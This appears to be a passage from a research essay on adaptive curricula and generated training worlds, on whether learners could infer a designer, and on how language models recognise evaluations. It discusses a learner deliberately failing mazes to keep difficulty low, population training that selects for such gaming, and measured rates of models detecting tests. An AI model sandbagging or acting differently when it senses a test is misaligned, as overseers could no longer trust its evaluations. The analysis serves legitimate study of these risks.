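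Dennis and colleagues match each kind of teacher to an old rule for choosing under ignorance: uniform randomization to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the hostile builder to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and PAIRED to Leonard Savage's minimax regret. They prove that the learner follows Savage's rule if the builder and the comparison learner respond perfectly to it and no side can gain by changing its behaviour. Training may never reach that point, and even if it does, someone still has to choose which rule to use.

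People also choose what the builder may place, how large the grid is, and what earns a reward. For instance, an "easy" maze is one that can be solved quickly because the reward includes a bonus for speed. The comparison learner also influences the tasks. Jiang reports that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the comparison learner.

### Replaying levels that surprise the critic

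A teacher can also work with a generator it doesn't control. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, keep a list of levels the learner has already played and decide which to repeat. They score each level by how badly the critic predicted the reward:

S = (1/T) Σ_t |V̂_t − V_t|

V_t is the critic's prediction at step t, V̂_t is the estimate after the episode, and T is the episode's length. A level that the learner sometimes solves should produce large prediction errors. If a level is impossible, the critic soon learns to predict failure, so sealed mazes tend to rank lower here too.

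If r_i is a level's rank by score and a_i is the number of episodes since the learner last played it, the chance of replaying it is

P_i = (1 − ρ) · r_i^(−1/β) / Σ_j r_j^(−1/β) + ρ · a_i / Σ_j a_j

The second part brings back levels whose scores are out of date. The designers choose ρ and β, and these choices matter a great deal. In the team's grid-world experiments, ρ was 0.3 and β was 0.1. When β is 0.1, the first part of the formula makes the top level 1,024 times as likely as the second and gives it 99.9 per cent of that part's probability. If β were 1 and there were 200 levels, the top level would get only 17 per cent. Jiang and colleagues also tried making probabilities proportional to scores, and always choosing the top level, but both tended to work less well than ranking. Their method improved generalization on ten of the sixteen Procgen games.

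In a later version, the learner trains only on replayed levels and tries new ones only so that the program can score them. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) proves that this change gives the method a guarantee at equilibrium, like PAIRED's.

The score only approximates regret, and researchers disagree about which approximation to use. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that the usual ones fail to identify challenging levels, and propose another. Some teams prefer learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's chance of success. Learnability reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the learner succeeds half the time. But a level decided by a coin toss also scores 0.25, however long the learner trains, so a teacher that uses learnability may keep choosing levels that depend only on luck.

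Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, compared the two measures in Kinetix, a collection of generated physics puzzles. In its most complex setting, level replay kept giving high priority to levels with low learnability. The team then kept the same replay rule but limited the size of the learner's weights and changed how its critic makes predictions, and performance improved. They point out that the same rule can produce different training levels for different learners, so the network's design is in effect one of the generator's settings.

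### When the curriculum changes the odds

A well-trained learner takes its prior from the training frequencies, so a teacher that changes those frequencies to speed up learning also changes what the learner expects. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their example is a self-driving car that must handle rare patches of invisible ice. A curriculum that shows it a lot of ice may produce a car that drives very slowly in fine weather.

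If τ is everything the learner has observed so far and θ the hidden facts of the level, the value of a policy is

V(π | τ) ∝ Σ_θ P(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π | τ, θ)

The curriculum changes only P(θ). If the observations already determine θ, only one term remains in the sum, so the change has no effect as long as the curriculum never rules out a world that can really occur. A driver who could see the ice would not have this problem. The change does harm when the learner has to act while θ is still hidden.

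Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which the learner kicks open locked doors between up to eight rooms, then eats an apple or a banana in the last one. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the learner cannot tell which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. In the true distribution the apple is correct in 70 per cent of levels, so always eating the apple gives an average reward of 2.1 and always eating the banana gives 3.0. The apple becomes the better choice once it is correct in more than about 77 per cent of levels. A curriculum that raised the proportion by eight percentage points would teach the learner to eat the apple, even though the banana is better in the true distribution.

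The replay curriculum pushed the apple's share up and down throughout training, because switching to the other fruit kept creating regret, and its learners did worst. Learners trained on the true distribution with no curriculum levelled off at an average of about 1.0, because they had trouble getting through the rooms. Learners did best when the curriculum chose the rooms but the program drew the correct fruit at the true odds, and they settled on the banana.

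### Correcting the odds

The compromise has a drawback when the hidden fact affects the whole episode. If the program always draws ice at its true, low rate, the learner rarely practises on it. Jiang and colleagues' main method, SAMPLR, instead lets the curriculum pick icy roads and corrects the experience the learner trains on.

At each step, the program uses the true frequencies and what has happened so far in the episode to calculate how likely each possible set of hidden facts is. It copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator and redraws the hidden facts there according to those probabilities. It then carries out the learner's action there, and the learner trains on the resulting reward and next state. The curriculum still determines which situations the car gets into, but the outcomes the learner trains on follow the true frequencies.

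In the racing experiment, each section of track had ice with probability q, and on ice the car could neither accelerate nor brake. The team drew q for each track from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which has an average of 1/16. After N₊ icy sections and N₋ dry ones, the expected rate for the rest of the track is

(1 + N₊) / (16 + N₊ + N₋)

After 34 sections, four of them icy, this is 5/50, or 10 per cent. The program redraws the unvisited sections from the corresponding distribution.

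The table gives average returns over ten training runs. The test tracks imitate Formula 1 circuits and are longer and more complex than the training tracks.

| Ice on the test track | Random tracks | Replay, uncorrected | Replay with ice at true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of sections | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
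| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched the best alternative at the true rate of ice and did better on icier tracks, clearly so from 40 per cent upwards. The uncorrected curriculum came last everywhere because it showed the learner too little ice, the opposite of the problem in the opening example. A regret-seeking teacher does not always favour hazards. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dry tracks allow higher returns and therefore leave more room for regret.

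The uncorrected curriculum seems to help hide the designer, because the learner's expectations about ice no longer match any number that a person typed in. But those expectations made it a worse driver, and SAMPLR corrects them by restoring a distribution that a person chose. It needs the true distribution as an input, and here the team chose Beta(1, 15) to represent a world where most days have little or no ice. Designers who care how the learner behaves under uncertainty therefore have a strong reason to restore their own frequencies.

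### Skill at the wrong levels

Garcin and colleagues found a related problem with teachers that create new levels. In their grid world, moss signals that the exit is near and lava that it is far away, so a learner that sees only a few squares should follow the moss. They made 512 levels with this pattern. Some methods trained on those levels. Others generated their own by placing tiles at random, then either kept the most promising results or edited them further.

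Learners trained by the adaptive generators played their own training levels well and the moss levels badly. The usual generalization gap doesn't reveal this, because these learners scored poorly on both the original moss levels and new ones. Garcin and colleagues therefore subtract the average return on the 512 original moss levels from the average return on the levels the teacher used. They regard a large difference as a sign that the learner has become competent at a different task from the one its designers intended.

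Other factors besides adaptation contributed. The generators started from random tiles and had no information about what moss meant. Plain domain randomization also produced levels very unlike the originals, though the difference in returns was small. Even replay restricted to the 512 original levels changed the mix, by repeating some levels more than others. The comparison used only three training runs per method.

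The team's solution trains a network to imitate the 512 levels and blends pairs of them into new ones. On unseen moss levels, its learners earned 1.25 times the return of those trained with the next best method. The method succeeded because its new levels preserved the pattern the designers had chosen.

### Difficulty that responds to success

An adaptive generator also adds a regularity that a fixed one lacks, because its worlds change in response to the learner's results. ADR widened the robot hand's randomization ranges after good performance, and PAIRED's builder moves on to different levels when the learner catches up. A learner could detect this pattern only by comparing successive levels with its record of success.

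Suppose each maze is one square wider or narrower than the last. In an unresponsive game, a coin toss decides which. In a responsive game, there is an 80 per cent chance that the maze grows after a success or shrinks after a failure, and otherwise it does the opposite. If a learner remembers 30 changes and 24 of them fit the responsive pattern, the odds that the game is responsive rise by a factor of 1.6^24 × 0.4^6, or about 325.

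Mazes that grew on a fixed schedule could seem to adapt to a learner that was winning most of its games. Losses would reveal the difference, because scheduled mazes keep growing after a loss. The learner could even lose on purpose to see whether the next maze shrank. If the maze shrank, the learner would know only that something was reacting to it, possibly an opponent that was also learning.

Designers can make the pattern harder to detect, as level replay does by mixing in levels that the learner hasn't played for a while. If changes in the levels matched the learner's results only 55 per cent of the time, the learner would typically need about 1,150 episodes to reach the same odds. But designers can't remove the pattern entirely, because a teacher that never responded to the learner would no longer be adaptive.

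Many learners can't make this comparison. The standard Procgen network processes each image separately, and the robot-hand controller starts every episode with an empty memory. Memory that lasts for several attempts at one level isn't enough either, because the difficulty changes between levels. A network's weights carry over between episodes, but they don't record which level followed which result.

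Some networks do have memory that spans episodes. The transformer in *Cross-Episodic Curriculum for Transformer Agents* (2023) takes in several episodes arranged along a curriculum, such as recordings of a learner that is gradually improving. It trains by predicting the recorded actions, which encourages it to use the trend but does less to encourage it to represent why the episodes come in that order. Since the recordings already exist, its own success can't change which episodes come next.

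### Would a learner take advantage?

A learner might exploit difficulty that adapts to its performance without representing a teacher at all. Suppose the game becomes permanently harder once a learner solves three mazes in a row. Every solved maze gives a reward of 1, and the learner solves all of the easy mazes but only a fifth of the hard ones. If it always does its best, it soon averages 0.2 per maze. If it deliberately fails every third maze, it averages 0.67 for as long as the game lasts.

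Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because it counts only the reward within each episode. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners meant to maximize only immediate reward actually do so. Their experiment had no curriculum, but it created a similar incentive. In each round of a game, cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should never cooperate.

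Plain learners almost always passed the test by not cooperating. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners cooperated, especially in large populations, although each one's training still counted only the current round. Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes failed even without population-based training, with learners cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Moving learners between copies of the game, so that a different learner received the benefit of cooperation, largely solved the problem in the game but not in a simulated news service.

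Engineers who run many networks through an adaptive curriculum and keep those with the highest training scores could therefore select for deliberate failure, even if no network remembers its previous episode. Choosing by scores on a fixed set of test levels would remove most of that incentive. The effect might also be too weak to matter in practice, since a single failure affects a real curriculum much less than it affects the next round of this game. The PAIRED and SAMPLR experiments don't settle the question, because they measured how well learners played, not whether they had detected the adaptation.

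### Levels written by a language model

The teacher can be a network that has learned from human writing. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had the language model Qwen3-235B write training levels for Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and combat. Their system, DiCode, picks an earlier level that the learner has begun to master and gives the model a description of it, along with the learner's success rates. The model describes a new level in words and then writes it as a Python program, which can change the landscape, the player's starting equipment, and rules such as the damage enemies do. The system discards programs that don't run.

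With DiCode, learners reached an average return of 48.55 in the real game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They also beat certain enemies in 11 to 15 per cent of episodes, which no other method's learners managed. When the language model wrote levels without the earlier level or the learner's results, the average return fell to 41.12, no better than the best alternative. The benefit in this system therefore came from responding to the learner, which might also reveal the teacher.

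That responsiveness leaves unusually clear traces. The average success rate on training levels stayed near 0.5 throughout, whereas a learner improving in a fixed set of worlds would succeed more often over time. DiCode also gives a bonus for completing a level's goal, normally set at twice the learner's recent average return in the real game, so the bonus rises from 40 to 90 as that average rises from 20 to 45. A learner that could track its rewards over a long period would find that the bonus grew with its own ability.

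People also wrote the first levels, the account of the game, the example programs, and the instructions for varying a level. They reserved a fifth of the training for the real game, whose engine limits what the model can change. The model's training on human text adds influences that nobody on the team selected. In one early level, the model provided ready-built workstations and extra supplies for making iron armour. When the learner did well, the model wrote a version without them and expanded the goal. Mitsides and colleagues call such behaviour "teacher-like" and say it arose spontaneously. It resembles how people teach, and the model's training text probably included a great deal about teaching, but giving help and then withdrawing it is also a sensible response to a rising success rate.

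Human taste can enter more directly. Mitsides and colleagues describe an earlier system, OMNI, that uses language models to select tasks according to human notions of what is interesting. A random maze program doesn't use such notions, so OMNI's tasks may carry traces of human taste that random mazes lack.

### Worlds produced by learned simulators

DiCode's levels still run on an engine that people programmed. Google DeepMind's Genie models replace the engine with a neural network, so nobody writes rules for gravity or collisions. The network has learned from video to generate each frame from the previous frames and the player's actions.

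However, much of the video that such a network might learn from shows other people's games. Those games have ledges within jumping distance and doors that lead somewhere, because their designers wanted players to be able to finish. A simulator that reproduces these features passes on the decisions of many other designers, and its own developers may not know which ones. Camera work could have a similar effect, since people usually point a camera at whatever they find important.

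Learned simulators also make mistakes that no designer intended. Mitsides and colleagues kept Craftax's engine partly because learned simulators often hallucinate events that break the world's rules. A person would notice if a wall vanished while they were looking away, but a learner trained in a world where walls vanish would have no reason to treat this as an error, and might learn to check whether walls are still there.

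Developers who add an adaptive teacher to a learned simulator still have to choose the usual settings. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies prioritized level replay to imagined worlds, using the critic's errors as the score and a fixed weight for levels that the learner hasn't visited recently. Each new level also has a randomly selected range of episode lengths, so somebody has still decided how long the learner may stay in a world that a network generated.

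## Does knowing the generator amount to knowing that someone made it?

A learner that noticed DiCode's bonus rising with its ability would know something about the generator, but it wouldn't yet know that people had written the rule for the bonus. A learner needs premises it can't get from the generated worlds alone to conclude that a generator has a maker.

Philosophers know this kind of reasoning from arguments for the existence of God. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God*, such arguments typically start from an observed property of the universe, hold that the property is persuasive evidence of design, and conclude that a designer is the best explanation. For generated worlds, the reasoning needs four claims:

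1. The tasks show regularities.
2. Something that selects among possible tasks explains the regularities better than chance does.
3. An agent with aims explains the selection better than an aimless process does.
4. The selection shows what the agent's aims are.

The meta-learning experiments show networks learning regularities and relying on them, but none of those networks had to compare an agent with an aimless process.

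### What twenty solvable mazes establish

Suppose half of all mazes with randomly placed walls have a route to the exit, and a learner has seen twenty mazes, all solvable. This is certain if a filter rejects unsolvable mazes, but the chance is only (1/2)^20, or one in 1,048,576, without a filter. The evidence therefore favours a filter by about a million to one. A learner that initially thought a filter a thousand times less likely than no filter would now favour it by about a thousand to one.

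Those odds apply equally to anything else that guarantees a route. Procgen makes its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which guarantees a route without rejecting any mazes. Joseph Kruskal published it in 1956 as a way to connect a set of points with the shortest total length, without games in mind. A programmer might choose it for its tidy corridors and get solvable mazes without considering whether the player can reach the cheese. A learner that inferred that this programmer cared about the player would be wrong, even with strong evidence that the mazes are always solvable.

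Nature can also act as the filter, as when running water carves a cave, and the filter can be in the observer. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life with a coarse net and concludes that the sea has no small fish. Suppose a learner's memory ends for good whenever it gets trapped. If it can remember twenty mazes, all of them were solvable, even if half of the mazes in its world are sealed. The million-to-one odds in favor of a filter on the mazes then disappear, because the learner would have the same memories with or without one.

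### Hume's objections

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine and so probably has a maker who resembles a human engineer. The sceptic Philo replies that we infer a builder from a house because we have seen people build houses, but nobody has seen anyone make a world. A network that has only ever played mazes has even less basis for inferring a maker than Cleanthes does, since it may never have seen anyone build anything.

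Philo adds that even a sound inference would reveal little about the maker. A fine ship may be the work of a dull carpenter who copied a design refined by others through generations of trial and error. Many people can work on one ship, so a world could have many makers. It could also be a beginner's first attempt, since abandoned. Generators fit this description fairly well. Teams write them, often from borrowed algorithms, and a method such as level replay produces a curriculum that none of its designers planned.

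He also offers explanations without a maker. A world might grow as a plant does, or matter might move at random until it falls into an arrangement that lasts, where any observer will find order. Like the learner whose memory ends when it is trapped, that observer could not have seen the failures.

These objections weaken the inference from selection to an agent, but they don't give a rule for when it is justified. It is sometimes justified, since archaeologists can recognize tools as things someone made.

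### What a designer would have to want

The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a rule, most fully in *Evidence and Evolution* (2008). An observation favours one hypothesis over another if the first makes the observation more probable than the second does. To apply this to a designer, we need the probability of the observation if there is a designer, which depends on what the designer wants and can do:

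P(observation | designer) = Σ_a P(a | designer) · P(observation | a)

The sum runs over a, the possible combinations of aims and abilities. William Paley's argument that a watch found on a heath must have had a maker works because we already know what human watchmakers want and can do. Sober thinks we have no such knowledge about the maker of the human eye. We can't just assume that the maker wanted eyes exactly like ours, because assumptions of that kind would make any observation certain and rescue any hypothesis. Sober applied the same rule to Stephen Jay Gould, a critic of design who had argued that a sensible designer would not have given the panda its clumsy thumb. That argument also assumes we know what the designer wanted.

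Suppose maze designers come in three equally common kinds: those who want the player to reach the exit, those who want to trap the player, and those who place walls at random. The chance that all twenty mazes are solvable is 1 for the first kind, 0 for the second, and about one in a million for the third, so the average is about 1/3. The evidence therefore favours a designer over random walls with no designer by about 350,000 to 1. But running water always leaves a passage, so the same evidence favours running water over a designer by 3 to 1.

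Seeing a billion solvable mazes could make it almost certain that the generator always produces solvable ones, but it would add no evidence for an agent. Water would also produce a solvable maze every time, so even if every designer wanted the player to reach the end, the mazes would be equally likely under both explanations.

Sober's demand for independent knowledge may be too strict. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) objects that it would rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid, and argues that the biological design argument is testable but conflicts with the evidence. Archaeologists, for example, might correctly conclude that somebody carved an object without knowing what it was for. Sober could answer that they already know a good deal about people and the tools they carve with. This answer seems right to me for archaeologists, but it also shows that the inference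 may need only some acquaintance with makers, even if the object's purpose is unknown.

### Adding the reward

A learner in a maze also knows where the reward is, and the reward's location and the maze's solvability together narrow the possible aims. Suppose each maze has ten dead ends, one of which is the exit, and the reward is always at the exit. If water carved the maze and an unrelated process fixed where rewards lie, the chance that this location would be the exit is 1 in 10. A designer who wants the player to arrive would certainly put the reward there. With the same three kinds of designer as before, the probability of the evidence is still about 1/3 for a designer but only 1/10 for water, so the evidence now favours a designer by about 3.3 to 1. It also nearly rules out the designers who set traps or don't care.

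The result depends on rewards having no natural link to exits. If the current washed food downstream, food would collect at the outlet in every cave. Animals also have rewards within reach that nobody arranged for them, partly because animals that could not reach food left no descendants.

A designer who wants the player to reach the exit might be training, testing or entertaining it, and the same maze would suit all three purposes. Difficulty is a better clue to the purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* ran random players for up to a million steps to confirm that they could not beat any level after the introductory one, and also required that people could finish each game in about 20 minutes. An examiner would want games like these, which are possible to win but not by luck. But evolution can produce this pattern too. A Madagascan orchid keeps its nectar at the bottom of a spur about 30 centimetres long,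 where a hawkmoth with a very long tongue can reach it but most insects can't.

Even a learner that inferred that it had an examiner would not know who the examiner was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* treats identifying the designer as a separate second step, which in theology means arguing that the designer is God. In a generated world, it would mean going from "someone is testing me" to "this particular company or species is testing me".

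### Reward as evidence of what its author wanted

If a learner assumes that a designer exists, it can calculate what the designer's aims are. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. Designers tend to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the particular training worlds they have in mind, but the same reward may lead to behaviour they would hate in other worlds.

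Let w* be the designer's true reward weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote down, and M̃ the training world. The model assumes

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a route the robot might take in M̃ when it pursues the written reward, and φ(ξ) lists the route's features, such as how many grass squares it crosses. The expectation E is therefore the expected true value, to the designer, of the behaviour that the written reward produces. β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. If β is zero, the written reward is no evidence about w\*. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a probability for each possible w\*.

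Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the designer wrote a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The test maps included 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten to account for. A robot that took the reward literally could drive straight through the lava. Under inverse reward design, the written reward gave the robot no information about lava, because every possible weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. The robot therefore chose the route that did best under the worst plausible reward, and usually avoided the lava.

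The method also worked when the robot saw terrain only as 50 numbers per square and the designer's reward was a direct function of those numbers. It did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into a known type. In that case, the behaviour the robot used as evidence followed the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers. This made it harder to find rewards that fitted the behaviour and to judge how uncertain those rewards were. A robot that avoids everything its designer never considered would also avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold.

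Suppose a designer can reward one of three things in CoinRun: touching the coin, reaching the right-hand end, or standing still. As long as the coin is always at the right-hand end, the first two rewards produce the same behaviour. A learner that sees the reward for touching the coin can't tell whether the designer cares about coins or about getting to the end.

Now suppose the generator moves the coin in half of the levels, so that a player who goes for the coin reaches the end only half the time. With β = 4 and full success worth 1, a designer who wants the player to get coins would choose the coin reward 87 per cent of the time, and one who wants the player to reach the end would choose it 12 per cent. The learner can now favour coins as the designer's aim by 7.4 to 1. Randomizing the coin's position removes one sign of the designer, the coin's fixed place, but makes the designer's aim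 easier to infer.

Additional rewards can add evidence if the designer chooses them separately. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and assumes that each reward depends only on the designer's true aim and the environment it was written for. If the designer chose the coin reward separately for three sets of levels, the odds would rise to about 400 to 1. A single reward that applies to a billion generated levels is still one choice. The odds would rise less if the designer copied the reward from one set to the next.

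None of this shows a learner discovering that it has a designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes as known the written reward, the alternatives the designer could have written, and how a robot would behave under each. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise starts from an unknown true reward that expresses a designer's preferences. An ordinary reinforcement learner has none of this information. It receives a number after each action, but not the formula that produces it.

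To add the missing possibility to the CoinRun example, suppose an aimless process would settle on each of the three rewards with equal probability, or 33.3 per cent. If the three aims are equally common among designers, a designer would choose the coin reward 33.4 per cent of the time, so seeing it gives the learner practically no evidence about whether there is a designer. If the learner somehow knew that nine in ten designers want coins, it would expect a designer to choose the coin reward 79 per cent of the time, and seeing that reward would favour a designer by 2.4 to 1. As Sober argues, a learner can use this calculation to detect a designer only if it already knows something about designers.

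### Where a learner could get a concept of makers

The robot-hand controller has little use for knowing that someone made the generator, because it would move its fingers the same way whether or not it believed an engineer had set gravity. Its memory also doesn't last between episodes, so any evidence it might collect over many worlds is available to it only through slow changes in its weights.

An agent that trains with other players in a wide range of generated worlds, as in XLand, has more evidence to draw on. In hide and seek, it does better if it can predict what its opponent wants. It may see players move objects to suit their goals, and could learn to infer from an arrangement of objects that a player with a certain goal has been there. That would give it the independent knowledge of aims and abilities that Sober requires. But XLand's players only move objects. They never lay floors,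 set the strength of gravity or decide what earns a reward. An agent that extended the idea to the whole world would be making the inference from houses to worlds that Philo objected to, though it might make it anyway, as people did.

No published experiment appears to have shown that either kind of learner concludes that someone made its world, or to have tested for this directly. The probes in the robot-hand work tested for properties of the cube, and the evaluations of XLand agents measured how well they played.

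A language model is trained on text about what designers want, how they write tests and what they tend to get wrong, so it doesn't have to build the concept of a maker from scratch. If it can recall where its tasks came from, it may not need to infer anything from their regularities.

The ARC Prize Foundation found an example while checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, on ARC puzzles. The foundation's software presents each grid as rows of whole numbers. In its written reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any link between numbers and colours. Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both numbers once in 90 tries on average.

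The colour code is arbitrary and a trace of the designer's choices, but it wasn't in the grids the model saw. The model recalled it after recognizing the format. This one excerpt doesn't show that the model thought of the puzzles as a test or of anyone as their author, since it could have recalled the code without thinking about who made it.

### Recognizing a test

Researchers have measured more directly whether language models recognize tests. Recognizing a test is close to inferring a purpose, since somebody sets a test to find something out.

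In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. There were 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. For each model, the team used a small sample to choose, from a list of twenty questions, up to five that best brought out its ability to tell the difference. Some questions were directly about whether the conversation was an evaluation. Others were about purpose, such as who benefits from the interaction, or whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good answer would look like.

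Li and colleagues scored each transcript by the share of questions to which a model answered "test". They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families.

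A model can recognize that a task came from a test without identifying testing as its purpose. On two sets of tests, one of software repairs and one of professional work, GPT-5.4 almost always recognized a test when asked about the transcript's origin, with scores above 0.89. When asked about the motivation behind the same transcripts, it scored between 0 and 0.05. These tests use realistic work, so the model may have attributed a practical purpose to tasks that came from a benchmark. The wording of the questions could also explain the difference.

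The scores reflect more than recognition of test designers. Differences between the models that produced the real-use transcripts explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, and every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Asking a model about tests may also make it suspect one. Li and colleagues' measure cancels this out only if the question raises suspicion equally for both kinds of transcript.

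Other measurements don't rely on questioning the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that all the models it covers distinguish internally between tests and real use, at least in some layers. Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools examine each transcript from its automated audits, and a judge then scores, from 1 to 10, the signs that the model recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. A score of 6 requires a link between the recognition and a particular choice the model made, so these figures exclude weaker or idle recognition and the overall rate could be higher.

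Forkast reports that the testing organization Apollo Research found signs of recognition in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more such signs in the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These percentages come from tests that differ in method and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the companies' models.

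Randomizing a test's content would do little to prevent this kind of recognition. A generator can produce a million puzzles that no model has memorized, but if each is a small grid of digits with a request for the missing one, a model trained on text about benchmarks can still recognize them as test items.

### An experiment for learners that have read nothing

An experiment could test whether agents that have never seen human writing make the same inference. It would need worlds where an agent causes a given regularity in some cases but not in others.

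Researchers could train agents in mazes from three sources. Two are other players that build mazes: "hosts", who earn a reward when visitors reach the exit, and "wardens", who earn one when visitors fail. The third is simulated water. The agent would watch the source at work, then play several of its mazes. The researchers would select solvable host and water mazes that match in size, corridor length and number of dead ends, so that the agent could not tell the two sources apart by appearance or success rate.

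In the test, every maze would contain a lever the agent never met in training, placed next to a blocked passage and in the same position whatever the source. An agent that represents the builder's aim should try the lever sooner in a host's maze than in a warden's, and should treat it like any other debris in a water-carved cave. If it behaves the same way everywhere, it has learned at most how each source shapes mazes. An agent could also pass the test by learning only that hosts' objects are good and wardens' are bad. To check for this, the researchers could introduce a new kind of builder with an unfamiliar aim, such as hoarding blue objects, and see whether the agent can work out what the builder's levers do after watching the builder make a few mazes.

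Success would show that the agent reasons about builders inside its world. To test whether it also thinks of the world itself as built, the researchers would remove all visible builders and change the generator only between long blocks of episodes. In some blocks, the generator would check that each maze had a reachable exit. In others, simulated water would produce equally solvable mazes. A probe already trained to separate host mazes from water mazes could then show whether the agent represents the checked worlds as something a host made. The researchers would also copy the "host" activity pattern into the network and see whether the agent began to search dead ends for hidden doors.

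Researchers would need a control group of agents trained with moving objects in place of players. If those agents searched the dead ends just as often after the same intervention, the pattern would probably represent something simpler than a maker, such as a high chance of finding a way through. Researchers could run a reduced version of the test on the robot-hand controller, with friction in place of mazes, but only if its memory carried over between episodes.
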